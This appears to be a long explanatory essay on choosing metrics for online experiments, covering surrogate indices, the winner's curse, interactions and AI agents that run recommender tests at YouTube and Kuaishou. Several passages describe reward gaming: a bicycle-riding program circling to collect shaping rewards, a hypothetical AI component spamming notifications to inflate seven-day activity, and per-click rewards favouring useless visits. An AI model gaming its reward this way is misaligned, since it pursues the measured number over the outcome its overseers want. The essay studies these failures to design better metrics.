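| Facebook removes some quality rules for a random group | After one month, people see about 0.4 percent more posts | After two years, they are less active |
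| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5 percent | By three months, watch time has recovered, and it rises above that of a holdout |
| Bing deliberately worsens its search results | People put more effort into rewording their searches | They gradually come back less often |

An earlier workshop paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), gives the details of the Facebook quality test and the YouTube change. It reports that the rules with the biggest effect at Facebook were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. Some of the evidence is thin, because the paper takes the two-year result from a journalist's book without giving its size, and the YouTube figures come from an employee quoted in Doerr's book.

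In all four cases, the early metric counted how much people did, while the later result depended on whether they had found it worthwhile. People with an established habit keep coming back for a while even if the service gets worse. Before the habit weakens, worse content can produce more activity, because people click on misleading headlines or have to search again. The reverse can happen with an improvement, as when Facebook sent fewer notifications and people perhaps learned that the remaining ones were worth opening.

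Content that generates more activity on these platforms is often lower quality. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they don't like it. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality.

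But engagement is still a useful proxy. Several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds. For months or years, these users spent much less time on the service and came back less. On Twitter, such a group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Most platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement but also give some weight to quality. Participants in the earlier workshop generally believed that many measures of quality improved retention further.

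Larkfield could use this pattern to decide which tests to extend. Making a results page load faster with better code is unlikely to harm the company later, but hiding the delivery fee until checkout is much more likely to, because orders may rise for two weeks before customers begin to feel cheated.

Sigerson and colleagues report that participants thought the published record exaggerates reversals, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. That is plausible, but the record also misses some reversals, because companies usually end a test that is going badly and so rarely learn that the change would have done well later. If YouTube had strictly applied a rule based on three weeks of watch time, it would have stopped demoting trashy videos and recorded the change as a failure. Netflix's comparison stopped at 63 days, too early to show a reversal that takes three months or two years.

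Even if short-run results rarely reverse in the long run, the reversals could do serious damage because they are concentrated in one kind of change. Random errors would partly cancel out across launches, but a company that keeps misjudging quality would push its service in the same direction each time, as Noronha remembers Bing doing when it filled its results page with suggestions.

### Predicting a long-run outcome from proxies

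When a company can't wait for the long-run outcome, it can try to predict the outcome from several proxies together. The prediction is called a surrogate index. Analysts first take old data on customers whose long-run outcome they know. They use it to find a function h that predicts the outcome Y from a customer's early proxies S:

h(s) = average Y among customers whose proxies are s

They then apply the same function to both groups in a new test:

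estimated long-run effect = average h(S) with the change − average h(S) without it

At Netflix, h was a weighted sum of a member's results on each of the first 14 days.

Like Larkfield's chain from load time to retention, the method gives the right answer only under full mediation, here by the proxies. *PROXIMA* (2026) traces the statistical work on such conditions to criteria that Prentice published in 1989. If W records whether a customer received the change, the condition is

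Y is independent of W, given S

Once the analysts know a customer's proxies, knowing whether she received the change should not improve their prediction of whether she will stay. The old data also has to show that the proxies affect whether customers stay, not just that the two are correlated, and the relationship has to hold for the new change.

Suppose Larkfield uses one proxy, whether a customer clicks on at least ten products in two weeks. In the old data, half of customers do. Of these, 90 percent are still customers a year later, compared with 70 percent of the rest, so overall retention is 80 percent. The search team now puts "special offer" labels on products whose prices haven't changed. The share of customers who click on at least ten products rises to 60 percent, but many people discover that the offers aren't real and lose trust in the shop.

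| | Ten clicks or more | Fewer clicks | Overall retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 50% of customers, 90% stay | 50% of customers, 70% stay | 80% |
| Prediction for the new page | 60% of customers, 90% stay | 40% of customers, 70% stay | 82% |
| Actual result of the new page | 60% of customers, 85% stay | 40% of customers, 65% stay | 77% |

The surrogate index predicted that retention would rise by two percentage points, but Larkfield's retention fell by three. Clicks did rise, and customers who clicked more were still more likely to stay. The prediction failed because the labels also reduced retention by disappointing customers, an effect the click count doesn't record. When a surrogate predicts the wrong sign for the long-run effect, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

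The prediction would also look very precise. With 10,000 customers in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 points, or 0.3 points either way, compared with 1.1 points either way for a direct measurement of retention. The surrogate index appears about four times as precise because its interval covers only the sampling error in clicks, not the possibility that clicks are the wrong thing to count. Workshop participants warned that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust in the method.

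The index can be wrong even if the labels annoy nobody. Perhaps loyal customers click a lot because they are loyal, and clicking doesn't make anyone stay. The extra clicks would then come from people who are no more loyal than before. The index would still predict a gain of two points, but retention would remain at 80 percent.

Pandora's experiment shows how badly non-experimental data can mislead. Goli and colleagues compared its results with estimates from several methods that use only the ordinary variation in how many advertisements people hear. Those estimates suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more advertising increased them, because subscribing let listeners avoid the advertisements.

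Larkfield could add proxies that might detect disappointment, such as complaints or products that people click on but don't buy. That makes the condition more believable, but the analysts have to anticipate how a change might do harm. *PROXIMA* instead suggests scoring how reliable an existing proxy has been and looking for groups of users for whom it fails.

Goodhart's law applies to surrogate indices too. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds a link between activity after seven days and activity after 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day goes up but no longer predicts activity on the sixtieth, even though the records are accurate. An AI component rewarded for seven-day activity could easily learn to do the same.

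### Learning from past experiments

Participants preferred to learn the relationship between short-run and long-run results from past experiments whenever possible. Across many old tests, an analyst can compare each change's effect on clicks with its later effect on retention. Customers receive each change at random, so those who were already loyal should not distort the comparison.

Short-run and long-run results can be correlated across tests even when the changes have no effect, because their measurement errors are correlated. Suppose Larkfield runs 100 tests of changes that do nothing. In some tests, chance will put slightly more loyal customers in the group with the change. Loyal customers click more and stay longer, so the change will appear to raise both clicks and retention. In other tests, both will appear to fall. If the analysts plot the 100 results, the points will clearly trend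 upward, and the analysts may conclude that raising clicks raises retention.

The slope of the line that they fit is approximately

slope = (C + c) / (V + v)

Here V is the variance of the true effects on clicks across tests, and C is the covariance of those effects with the true effects on retention. Lowercase v and c are the same quantities for the sampling errors. Suppose the changes affect clicks but clicks have no effect on retention, so C is 0. If V is 1, v is 4 and c is 2, the slope is 0.4 when it should be 0. With 100 times as many customers in each test, v falls to 0.04 and c to 0.02, and the slope drops to about 0.02.

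Most companies can't make their tests 100 times larger, but they can randomly split each test in half and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the sampling errors are independent, so c disappears.

This error also makes the agreement between Netflix's two-week and two-month results harder to interpret. Both results come from the same members, so if chance gave one group more enthusiastic viewers, that group will probably look good on both day 14 and day 63. Zhang and colleagues compared their predictions with what Netflix measured at 63 days, which is not quite the same as the true effect.

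### Why practitioners prefer simple surrogates

The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the long-run metric itself, which the workshop calls an autosurrogate. A company that cares about daily users in six months looks at daily users this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that autosurrogates are often hard to beat.

One reason is that the short-run period is part of the long-run one. When the long-run metric is an average over 63 days, the first 14 days make up 22 percent of it. Using the autosurrogate also requires less guessing about how a change will affect people. If Larkfield's false offers put some customers off within two weeks, a count of returning customers will fall even if nobody thought to measure disappointment, while a click count could keep rising.

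Short-run results predict long-run results less well when the outcome has no short-run version. A two-week test can't show how many people will use a service in a given month, and most travellers won't book another holiday within two weeks. Early revenue is a poor guide to later revenue when a company can raise early revenue in ways that reduce engagement, and a radically new product may not follow the pattern of earlier ones. Larkfield's one-year retention has no short-run version either. The closest thing the company can observe is whether customers order again in the second week, which is related to retention but isn't an early part of it.

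Participants also usually judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run metric, which is an easier test than predicting the size of the effect. An autosurrogate would pass this test for Pinterest's badges, even though the gain fell by almost two-thirds.

More elaborate indices can use dozens of proxies and flexible statistical models, which makes it more plausible that they capture every way a change affects the outcome. But managers often need to know why an index moved. Participants were generally sceptical of black-box indices and found that being unable to explain a movement eroded trust. A manager who can see that an index rose because of clicks on "special offer" labels, for example, has a chance to object.

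The preference for models people can interpret is partly about persuading managers, but Hohnhold and colleagues found that limiting themselves to such models also improved predictions for new cases. They had very few observations, since each one was a study that usually lasted about three months, and an elaborate model can easily fit chance patterns in so little data. To learn a surrogate index purely from experiments, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many don't have enough.

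Companies can also judge a surrogate by the launches it would have produced. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix estimated how much each of several launch rules would have raised its north star metric in total across past tests. A rule based on a biased proxy may produce the largest gain if the proxy is sensitive enough to detect many more good changes. The result is a reasonable guide for similar tests, and Netflix chose past tests that resembled the ones it wanted to judge.

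### Blending a proxy with the north star

Sometimes a company can observe its north star metric during a test, but the metric is too noisy to be much use alone. Chou, in his 2026 paper on blending, proposes combining it with a proxy:

blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star

The proxy's weight, *a*, lies between 0 and 1. In a small test, the north star measurement is mostly noise, so *a* should be high. In a very large test, the company can measure the north star well and hardly needs a proxy, so *a* should be close to zero. The better the proxy has tracked the north star in past tests, the higher *a* should be.

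Chou chooses the weights that produce the greatest expected gain in the north star, counting only the changes that the company would launch. For reasonably large tests, they are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ describes how the true effects on the metrics vary together across past tests. Γ is the part of Σ that relates each metric to the north star. Ω describes the variation among individual customers. As in Chou's formula for the size of a test, n is the group size and z is the significance threshold. As n grows, the term with Ω shrinks and the weight moves to the north star.

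In Chou's main simulated example, the true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives the proxy 93 percent of the weight with 1,000 customers in each group, but only 11 percent with 20,000.

Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with a total of 50 versions. The north star was what he calls plays, and the proxy was clicks. About 60 percent of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25 percent had one on plays. With fewer than about two million members in each group, the best rule used only clicks. At the typical size of five million, it gave 52 percent of the weight to clicks and 48 percent to plays. At 25 million, it gave about 90 percent of the weight to plays.

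The simulations also showed a danger in relying on a proxy alone. If a change does nothing for the north star, a test of the north star will wrongly show a gain 5 percent of the time, however large the test is. A test of an imperfect proxy will do so more often, and its error rate rises with the number of customers, because a larger test can detect smaller movements in the proxy that don't help the north star. A company that doubts a proxy can therefore make its decisions worse by running a bigger test of the same proxy.

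In Chou's estimates, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size of test that Netflix had run. Clicks alone also did better than plays alone across that range, so a sensitive proxy was useful despite its faults. But the method can't correct for effects that appear after the test. If Larkfield's customers take three months to lose trust in its offers, a two-week blend of clicks and repeat orders may miss the damage.

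### How far the evidence reaches

Sigerson and colleagues concede that there is little systematic, public evidence on how effects develop over time. Long tests are expensive to maintain, and while they run, some users go without a change the company believes is better.

The tests that companies continue are also unusual. Teams tend to end an ordinary test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they save dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important launches. Because they stop obviously bad changes soonest, they have more evidence that early gains last than that early losses last. They have to assume that a surrogate works equally well for gains and losses.

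The feature being tested may change during a long test. A company often keeps improving a new design, and a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data. The result after a year then reflects the original feature and all the later changes together. Some of the longest holdouts combine many launches on purpose, so they can't show the effect of any single launch.

A few long experiments would still be valuable. Participants broadly agreed that a company cannot validate a surrogate index without them, and that even one or a few can show how well the index forecasts. To test its surrogate where a reversal is most likely, Larkfield might keep some customers on the old version for a year when it makes a risky change, such as a new delivery fee or a new way of labelling offers.

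None of these experiments ran for close to ten years. Pandora's lasted 21 months and Facebook's quality holdout about two years, so the link between retention next year and profit in ten years remains an assumption. Tests on individual users also leave out much of what determines that profit. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that such tests can't measure how advertisers and publishers respond. At Larkfield, a test like this wouldn't measure how suppliers and rival grocers react once every customer has the new page.

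The long-run outcomes in this research are also mostly outcomes that matter to the business, such as visits, retention and revenue, and a metric that predicts them well may not predict whether people are better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who got a major change to the ranking of posts and users held out from it for six months. Such changes usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect. A finding of no difference therefore can't rule out a small effect on each person, which could add up across billions of users.

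## Do gains on separate metrics add up?

Suppose every test at Larkfield predicted the long run perfectly, and the company launched only changes that helped. It could still end up worse off, because it tests each change separately but customers get all of them together.

Say the search team removes the photographs from the results page to make it load faster. Customers can still read the descriptions, and orders per 100 customers rise from 50 to 51. Meanwhile another team cuts the descriptions down to brand names, which makes the page easier to scan. Customers can still look at the photographs, and orders again rise from 50 to 51. If Larkfield launches both changes, customers see only brand names and can't tell what they are buying.

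| Orders per 100 customers | Full descriptions | Brand names only |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 | 51 |
| No photographs | 51 | 46 |

If the gains added up, the page with both changes would get 52 orders. It gets 46, and statisticians call the difference of six an interaction between the two changes.

Whether Larkfield notices depends on how it runs its tests. If it tests the second change after launching the first, it will see orders fall from 51 to 46. If it runs both tests at once, each on a random half of all customers, a quarter of customers get both changes. Each change then appears to reduce orders by two, and Larkfield rejects both, although either one alone would have helped. The riskiest setup is two small tests, each on 5 percent of customers. Hardly anyone sees both changes, so each appears to help, and the two teams may launch on the same day. OpenAI had a similar problem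 in 2025 with a ChatGPT update whose parts had looked good separately.

It is enough for Larkfield if each change helps regardless of what else the company has launched. Every launch then makes the service better, even if the total gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

Microsoft's experimenters have reported that unexpected interactions between tests are rare and tiny, but tiny losses can add up because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Suppose Larkfield launches 100 changes that each raise orders by 0.1 percent alone, and each pair loses 0.002 percent through an interaction, which is too little for any ordinary test to detect. The 100 changes make 4,950 pairs, so the interactions reduce orders by 9.9 percent and cancel nearly all of the 10 percent gain. This may have happened on Bing's crowded results page, since one box of suggestions does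 little harm but ten push the results off the screen.

### A short-term score that accounts for the future

Changes also affect what a company can earn later. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to take account of this one step at a time. Let V(s) be the most profit a company can expect from now on if it is in state s, with profit one period later counting γ times as much as profit today. Bellman's equation is

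V(s) = the highest possible value of [profit now + γ × V(next state)]

The expression in brackets is a short-term score, since it extends only one step ahead. A company that always took the action with the highest score would follow the best long-term plan. The ideal metric for a feature is therefore its immediate profit plus the long-run value of the state it leads to.

Suppose a customer who trusts Larkfield brings in $10 of profit a month and a wary one brings in $4. Customers stay trusting or wary unless Larkfield changes them, and γ is 0.98 per month. A trusting customer is then worth $500 in the long run and a wary one $200. False "special offer" labels, which wary customers ignore, would raise this month's profit from each trusting customer by $3 but make 2 percent of trusting customers permanently wary.

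- Without labels, the score is 10 + 0.98 × 500 = $500.
- With labels, it is 13 + 0.98 × (0.98 × 500 + 0.02 × 200) = $497.12.

Monthly profit favours the labels, while Bellman's score correctly rejects them after a single month.

To use this score, Larkfield would have to know what every kind of customer is worth over the long run, which it can't observe. The state must also include everything about customers that affects later profit, and Larkfield has no record of which customers trust it. A surrogate index is in effect an attempt to estimate V from the few things a company does record. Sigerson and colleagues mention models of this kind, in which the current state is enough to predict the next one, as a possible way to project the effects of a permanent change.

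V also assumes that everyone who acts later will act well. If next quarter's team is going to waste a customer's trust, that trust is worth less than $500.

### Rewards for progress

Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, face the same difficulty when the reward comes only at the end of a long task. They often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

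Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to a new state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which plan is best. They also proved that any other added reward could make a worse plan look best, and that a developer can't rule this out without knowing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to the rewards that keeps the best plan the same in a given task.

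Suppose an AI component arranges Larkfield's results page and earns $10 for each order. To help it learn, the developers give the results page a potential of 0, a product page 2, a full basket 6 and the end of the visit 0. A visit is short, so γ can be 1. If a customer opens a product, puts it in the basket and orders it, the component gets extra rewards of 2, 4 and −6, which add up to zero. If a customer opens ten products, returns to the results page after each one and leaves without ordering, the component gets 2 and then −2 ten times, which also adds up to zero.

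Now suppose the developers simply pay $2 whenever a customer opens a product.

| Visit | Order profit | Total with potentials | Total with $2 per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens one product and orders it | $10 | $10 | $12 |
| Opens ten products and leaves | $0 | $0 | $20 |

Rewarding a component for each click makes a useless visit score higher than a useful one. Rewards based on potentials avoid this because the component loses the reward it gained for the customer's progress whenever the customer goes backwards.

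If the developers choose the potentials badly, learning slows down but the best plan stays the same. They still need the real long-run reward, because the theorem is about extra rewards added to it. If Larkfield stopped counting after two weeks, the extra rewards would no longer cancel. The total would depend on the potentials of the states customers were in on the last day, and it would reliably identify the right plan only if those potentials matched V. Most companies that reward progress are in this position, since they have no long-run profit figure to add the rewards to.

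### Scores for separate teams and AI components

A company also has many teams acting at once. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who were studying groups of learning agents at NASA, asked how to score each agent if the whole group is meant to raise a common score G. Their main requirement was that when one agent changes its action and the others don't, its score should rise only if G rises and fall only if G falls. Milliseconds saved doesn't meet this requirement, because the search team can raise that score by removing photographs even when orders fall.

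Giving every agent G itself meets the requirement, but G reflects what everyone does. Six engineers who earned a share of Larkfield's total profit could hardly tell whether their own work had affected it. Wolpert and Tumer's solution is now usually called the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i doing some fixed default instead)

Agent i can't influence the second term, because that term replaces i's action with the default. So when i changes its action, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G does. Subtracting the second term also removes much of what the other agents contributed, which makes i's own effect easier to see.

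In the example with the photographs, G is the number of orders and the default is to leave the page alone. Once both changes are live, each team's difference reward is 46 − 51 = −5, so each team has a reason to undo its change. Together the rewards come to −10, although orders have fallen by only four. A team can use its difference reward to decide which way to move, but a company that used these rewards to divide up credit would get the wrong amounts.

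An A/B test measures nearly the same thing as a difference reward, because it compares the service with and without one change, with everything else unchanged. To get the full benefit, Larkfield would have to measure G itself in the test and repeat the test whenever other teams changed something important. It would also have to know what would happen without each agent. That is easy to find out for a page layout, but for an AI component that tests code, Larkfield would have to let some code through untested and see how much harm that did.

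Even with perfect difference rewards, teams will miss some gains. Suppose that two-hour delivery slots alone would lose money and a new way of packing orders alone would raise costs, but doing both would be profitable. Neither team could discover this by changing only its own part, so someone has to propose the two changes together.

### Why the sum of the wins is too large

Giorgio Martini, an economist who worked at LinkedIn before joining a firm that sells testing software, says most analysts have added up the reported gains from a group of tests and gotten a total that nobody can believe. Interactions are one possible reason, but a more common one is the winner's curse. Companies launch the changes that did best in tests, and some of those did well partly by luck.

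Suppose Larkfield tests 100 changes, each with a true effect of raising orders by 0.1 percent. The standard error of each test, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is also 0.1 percent. Larkfield launches a change if its measured effect is above 0.196 percent. About 17 changes pass, and their measured gains average 0.25 percent, because a change can pass only if chance raises its measured effect. Larkfield's analysts add up these gains and report a total of 4.2 percent, but the real total is 1.7 percent.

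Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, gives the general formula. If a change has a true effect Δ, its test has a standard error τ and the company launches above a threshold k, the measured effect of a launched change is too high on average by

τ × φ(x) / (1 − Φ(x)), where x = (k − Δ)/τ

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution (this Φ is unrelated to the potentials above). The excess is always positive, and is larger when tests are less likely to detect a real effect. If Larkfield used a quarter as many customers in each test, a change worth 0.1 percent that passed would appear to be worth 0.48 percent. If Larkfield judged a team by its summed wins, the team would therefore look better if it ran many small tests.

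In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied the problem at Airbnb and proposed a way to estimate the excess and subtract it from the total. Kessler used a different correction on Amazon's 2023 tests. It moves each result toward the average effect of all changes, by a larger fraction when the test was noisier. For example, if true effects vary about as much as the sampling error, it moves each result halfway to the average.

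After the correction, the total effect of Amazon's launches on a measure of engagement was 41 percent of the simple sum. The correction also changed how the product groups compared. One group's contribution fell from 3.0 to 0.6 percent of the simple sum, while another's fell from 2.6 to 1.1 percent. A manager who allocated the budget according to the simple sum would have favoured the first group, even though the second contributed more.

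These figures come from a statistical model, because nobody measured the true total. Kessler assumed that every test followed the same launch rule, that true effects follow a normal distribution and that launches don't interact. In Kessler's simulations, the correction was better than the simple sum except when true effects were more than twice as spread out as the company believed.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* explains that the excess shrinks only when each test has more users. Running more tests just gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. At Netflix, the researchers instead split the users in each past test, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure its effect, so that luck in the choice couldn't inflate the measurement. With this method, they estimated that a new launch rule would have raised the total gain from 123 past tests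 by about 33 percent, and Netflix adopted the rule.

One drawback of uniform corrections is that they shrink a very strong result by the same proportion as a doubtful one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for Meta that adjusts the correction to each result. If true effects average zero and vary as much as the sampling error, a uniform correction halves every result. Their formula reduces a result of two standard errors to about 1.1, but a result of ten only to about 9.6. They also warn that such corrections are not enough if a company tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the tests that passed.

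Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Valuing Winners* that the winner's curse also affects companies that test several versions of one change. If ten versions are equally good, the best result will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With a thousand versions, which an AI component could easily produce, it will be too high by about 3.2.

All 17 of Larkfield's changes helped, so launching them was not a mistake. But the leaders would overestimate the total improvement, and if Larkfield rewarded an AI component for measured gains, more than half of its reward would come from luck.

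### Measuring many launches together

Spotify warns that ten gains of 1 percent may produce much more or much less than 10 percent. Its *Cumulative holdback evaluation* describes how to measure the total directly. The company keeps a small group of users, typically 1 to 5 percent, on the old version while everyone else gets each new launch, and later compares the two groups. The difference includes all the interactions between the launches. The winner's curse doesn't affect it because the company doesn't use this comparison to choose launches.

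A holdout can also detect the combined effect of changes that are each too small for ordinary tests to detect. Larkfield would have needed 49 million customers in each group to detect one change that raises retention by 0.02 percentage points. If it has five million customers and keeps 2 percent of them on the old version, it can measure the combined effect of all its changes on retention to within about 0.25 points. Twenty such changes would raise retention by 0.4 points if their effects add up, and the holdout would probably detect an increase of that size.

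If the total came to only 0.1 points, though, Larkfield would know that something had gone wrong but not where to look. Sigerson and colleagues say that how to find the important interactions in such an experiment is an open problem.

Holdouts and ordinary tests can both overstate gains when users compete for a limited supply. Suppose Larkfield has a fixed number of delivery slots, and a new page helps half of its customers book ten more, leaving ten fewer for the other half. The test shows a difference of 20, but launching the page to everyone would gain nothing. Holtz and Aral (2020), who ran simulations using Airbnb data, report that this interference is common in online marketplaces and can inflate estimates by 100 percent. To avoid it, Larkfield could compare whole cities instead of individual customers.

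### Why a few goals can work better than many

*Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) found that simulated companies stopped improving when they gave every team the full list of goals and forbade changes that worsened any of them. This rule seems safer because a gain on one metric may be a loss on another.

Each simulated company had four departments and made 24 decisions, each with two options. It had between one and eight goals, and every decision affected all of them. The researchers drew the effects at random between 0 and 1, so the goals were almost unrelated. In each of 250 periods, the company tried the other option for one decision and kept the change only if it didn't lower performance on any goal. Overall performance was the average across all the goals and started at about 0.5.

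With one goal, performance rose to about 0.66. With two it reached about 0.58, and with eight it stayed at 0.5. A short calculation explains why, at least for companies whose decisions don't affect one another. Each goal favours one of a decision's two options, as if by the toss of a coin. The company can settle on the better option only if all G goals favour the same one, which has a probability of 1/2^(G−1). When they do agree, that decision contributes 2/3 on average instead of 1/2. Performance should therefore end at

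0.5 + (1/6) / 2^(G−1)

This gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two, 0.52 for four and 0.50 for eight. Eight goals all agree on only one decision in 128. The pattern was the same in simulations where decisions affected one another.

Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of narrowing people's attention while still judging the company on every goal. The whole company could pursue a single goal throughout, each department could have its own goals, or the company could pursue one goal at a time and switch periodically. They compare the last approach to that of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, which concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, then costs, then expanding abroad.

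All three did better than pursuing everything at once. With four goals, they were about equally good. With eight, giving each department its own goals worked best, because somebody was then working on every goal. Each time the company switched goals, it undid some of its earlier progress and performance fell sharply.

This is a good reason to use partial metrics like load time. A team with one target can make changes that a team with eight targets would have to reject. Some of those changes hurt other goals and some help them, and if the goals are unrelated, these side effects roughly cancel. But the benefit can be small. In the simple version of the model, a company that pursues one of its eight goals raises its performance on that goal from 0.5 to 0.67 and leaves the others unchanged, so its overall performance rises only to 0.52.

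The result also depends on managers being unable to weigh one goal against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite psychological research showing that people are bad at this, and they acknowledge that the problem would disappear if people could reduce every effect to a single number. Larkfield's OEC does this for orders and visits. An AI component could easily do it for fifty metrics, but somebody would still have to decide how many late deliveries to accept for one extra order.

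Guardrails can cause the same freeze. If Larkfield had eight independent guardrails and each one wrongly signalled harm in 5 percent of tests, it would block about 34 percent of harmless changes. This is a reason to use few guardrails and allow small losses on them.

In the simulations, dividing the goals among departments worked less well when the departments' decisions strongly affected one another. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* reports later research in which companies coped better with several goals when they frequently coordinated face to face, and worse when they relied on information technology to coordinate. If that carries over to AI components, which coordinate entirely through software, they may need more deliberate checks on how their work fits together.

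The case for a single goal fails when goals conflict. Ethiraj and Levinthal found that among companies whose goals happened to be negatively related, pursuing one goal throughout hurt overall performance, and switching between goals worked better. Load time is a reasonable target for Larkfield's search team while there is still slow code to fix, because fixing it takes nothing away from customers. Once the team can gain speed only by removing photographs or allergy information, speed conflicts with usefulness, and the same target starts to do harm.

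## What AI agents that run product experiments have achieved

In 2022 Barak imagined AI components that propose a feature, write the code, test it, deploy it and evaluate the result. Several companies now have systems that do most of this. Nearly all of them work on recommender systems, the software that decides which videos, posts or products each person sees. A few lines of code can change what millions of people see, and the company can measure how they respond within days.

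### YouTube's two agents

YouTube's system is among the best described. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, divide the task into two levels. At the lower level, a ranking model learns from records of what people did. It learns to predict a reward, a score that combines signals such as watch time and survey answers. Training finds the model weights θ with the smallest error:

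θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

D is the recorded data and L measures the error. Φ stands for everything the engineers choose beforehand, including the structure of the model, the method that adjusts its weights, and the reward itself. The upper level is the choice of Φ:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for YouTube's north star metrics, G for the use of resources such as computing power, and C for the limit on that use. YouTube can train a model in hours, but it can measure M only by showing the model's choices to real users and waiting days or weeks for a noisy result. Engineers used to do the upper level by hand, but YouTube gave that work to two agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025.

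The fast agent runs every five minutes. It proposes changes, trains models with them and scores the models on a proxy metric, without involving users. The slow agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, puts the best into live tests, collects the north star results and ends tests that no longer look promising. Both agents read a shared journal of every configuration tried, with its proxy score and any live result, so the fast agent can avoid changes that resemble ones that scored well but failed with users.

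The slow agent's prompt also contains a guardrail, an instruction to keep a third metric from rising by more than 1 percent. A language model can misread or ignore an instruction, so protection depends on engineers reviewing the results at the end. People's only other role is to supply the initial research idea.

The fast agent works in three roles. One changes the training method and another the model's structure, and both try to reduce the error L. The third looks for patterns in user records, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and uses them to write a new formula for the reward. It then scores the new model on a proxy other than L, such as how well its predictions match which videos people later watched for a long time. It can't use L to compare two rewards, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction,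 and so will have a smaller error.

YouTube's staff still choose the north star metrics, but an agent now sets the recommender's day-to-day measure of success. At Larkfield, this would be like letting an AI component rewrite the OEC instead of just speeding up the page. Barak left the choice of metrics to people.

### What the YouTube agents found

Wang and colleagues report seven changes to the recommendations on the page where people watch YouTube videos. Six significantly raised a metric for that page, by 0.09 to 0.21 percent, and four significantly raised a metric for YouTube as a whole, by 0.05 or 0.06 percent each. One of those six raised the page's metric by 0.12 percent with no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, where the estimate was slightly negative. The agents also made training eight times faster.

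The new reward included a signal of whether a person was actively engaging with the site. It raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.05 percent and the page's metric by 0.17 percent. In another case, engineers had spent several months trying to tune a reward to improve both metrics. The slow agent improved both in two weeks by adjusting four numbers.

On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 percent of people's launches from the previous six months when measured by the YouTube-level metric, and 73 percent when measured by the page's own metric. A typical human launch would beat 50 percent, so the agents did better than people on both metrics, by a wider margin on the page's own.

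This comparison counts only changes that launched. The agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when people ran them, and the paper doesn't report how many live tests it took to find each launch. If the agents had tested 100 useless changes as precisely as the ones that launched, the best would have appeared to raise the YouTube-level metric by about 0.04 to 0.06 percent through luck alone, as much as the gains reported. A repeat test on new users would show whether those gains were real, but the paper doesn't report one. Several of the gains on the page's metric are large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

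The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They did this only for the role that changes the training method, and they measured the proxy error (lower is better), averaged over six runs of 70 ideas each.

| Version of the agent | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| Full system | −0.84 |
| Sees only the five best past results | −0.72 |
| Not told that it is an expert | −0.52 |
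| Sees past results in order of date instead of score | 0.06 |
| Sees only the best past result | 0.11 |
| Uses a smaller model | 0.85 |
| Sees no past results | 1.05 |

The journal and the stronger model clearly helped. Wang and colleagues also call the expert role critical, but the uncertainty on those two scores is almost a full point either way, so the data don't support that claim.

### Kuaishou's AgentX

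The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has a system that covers more of Barak's five steps. Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentX*, describe one agent that proposes ideas, one that writes the code and one that runs the live test and judges it. In three weeks, three copies of the system took 374 ideas through this process:

| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 374 |
| Passed review | 106 |
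| Coded and put into a live test | 100 |
| Good enough to launch | 10 |

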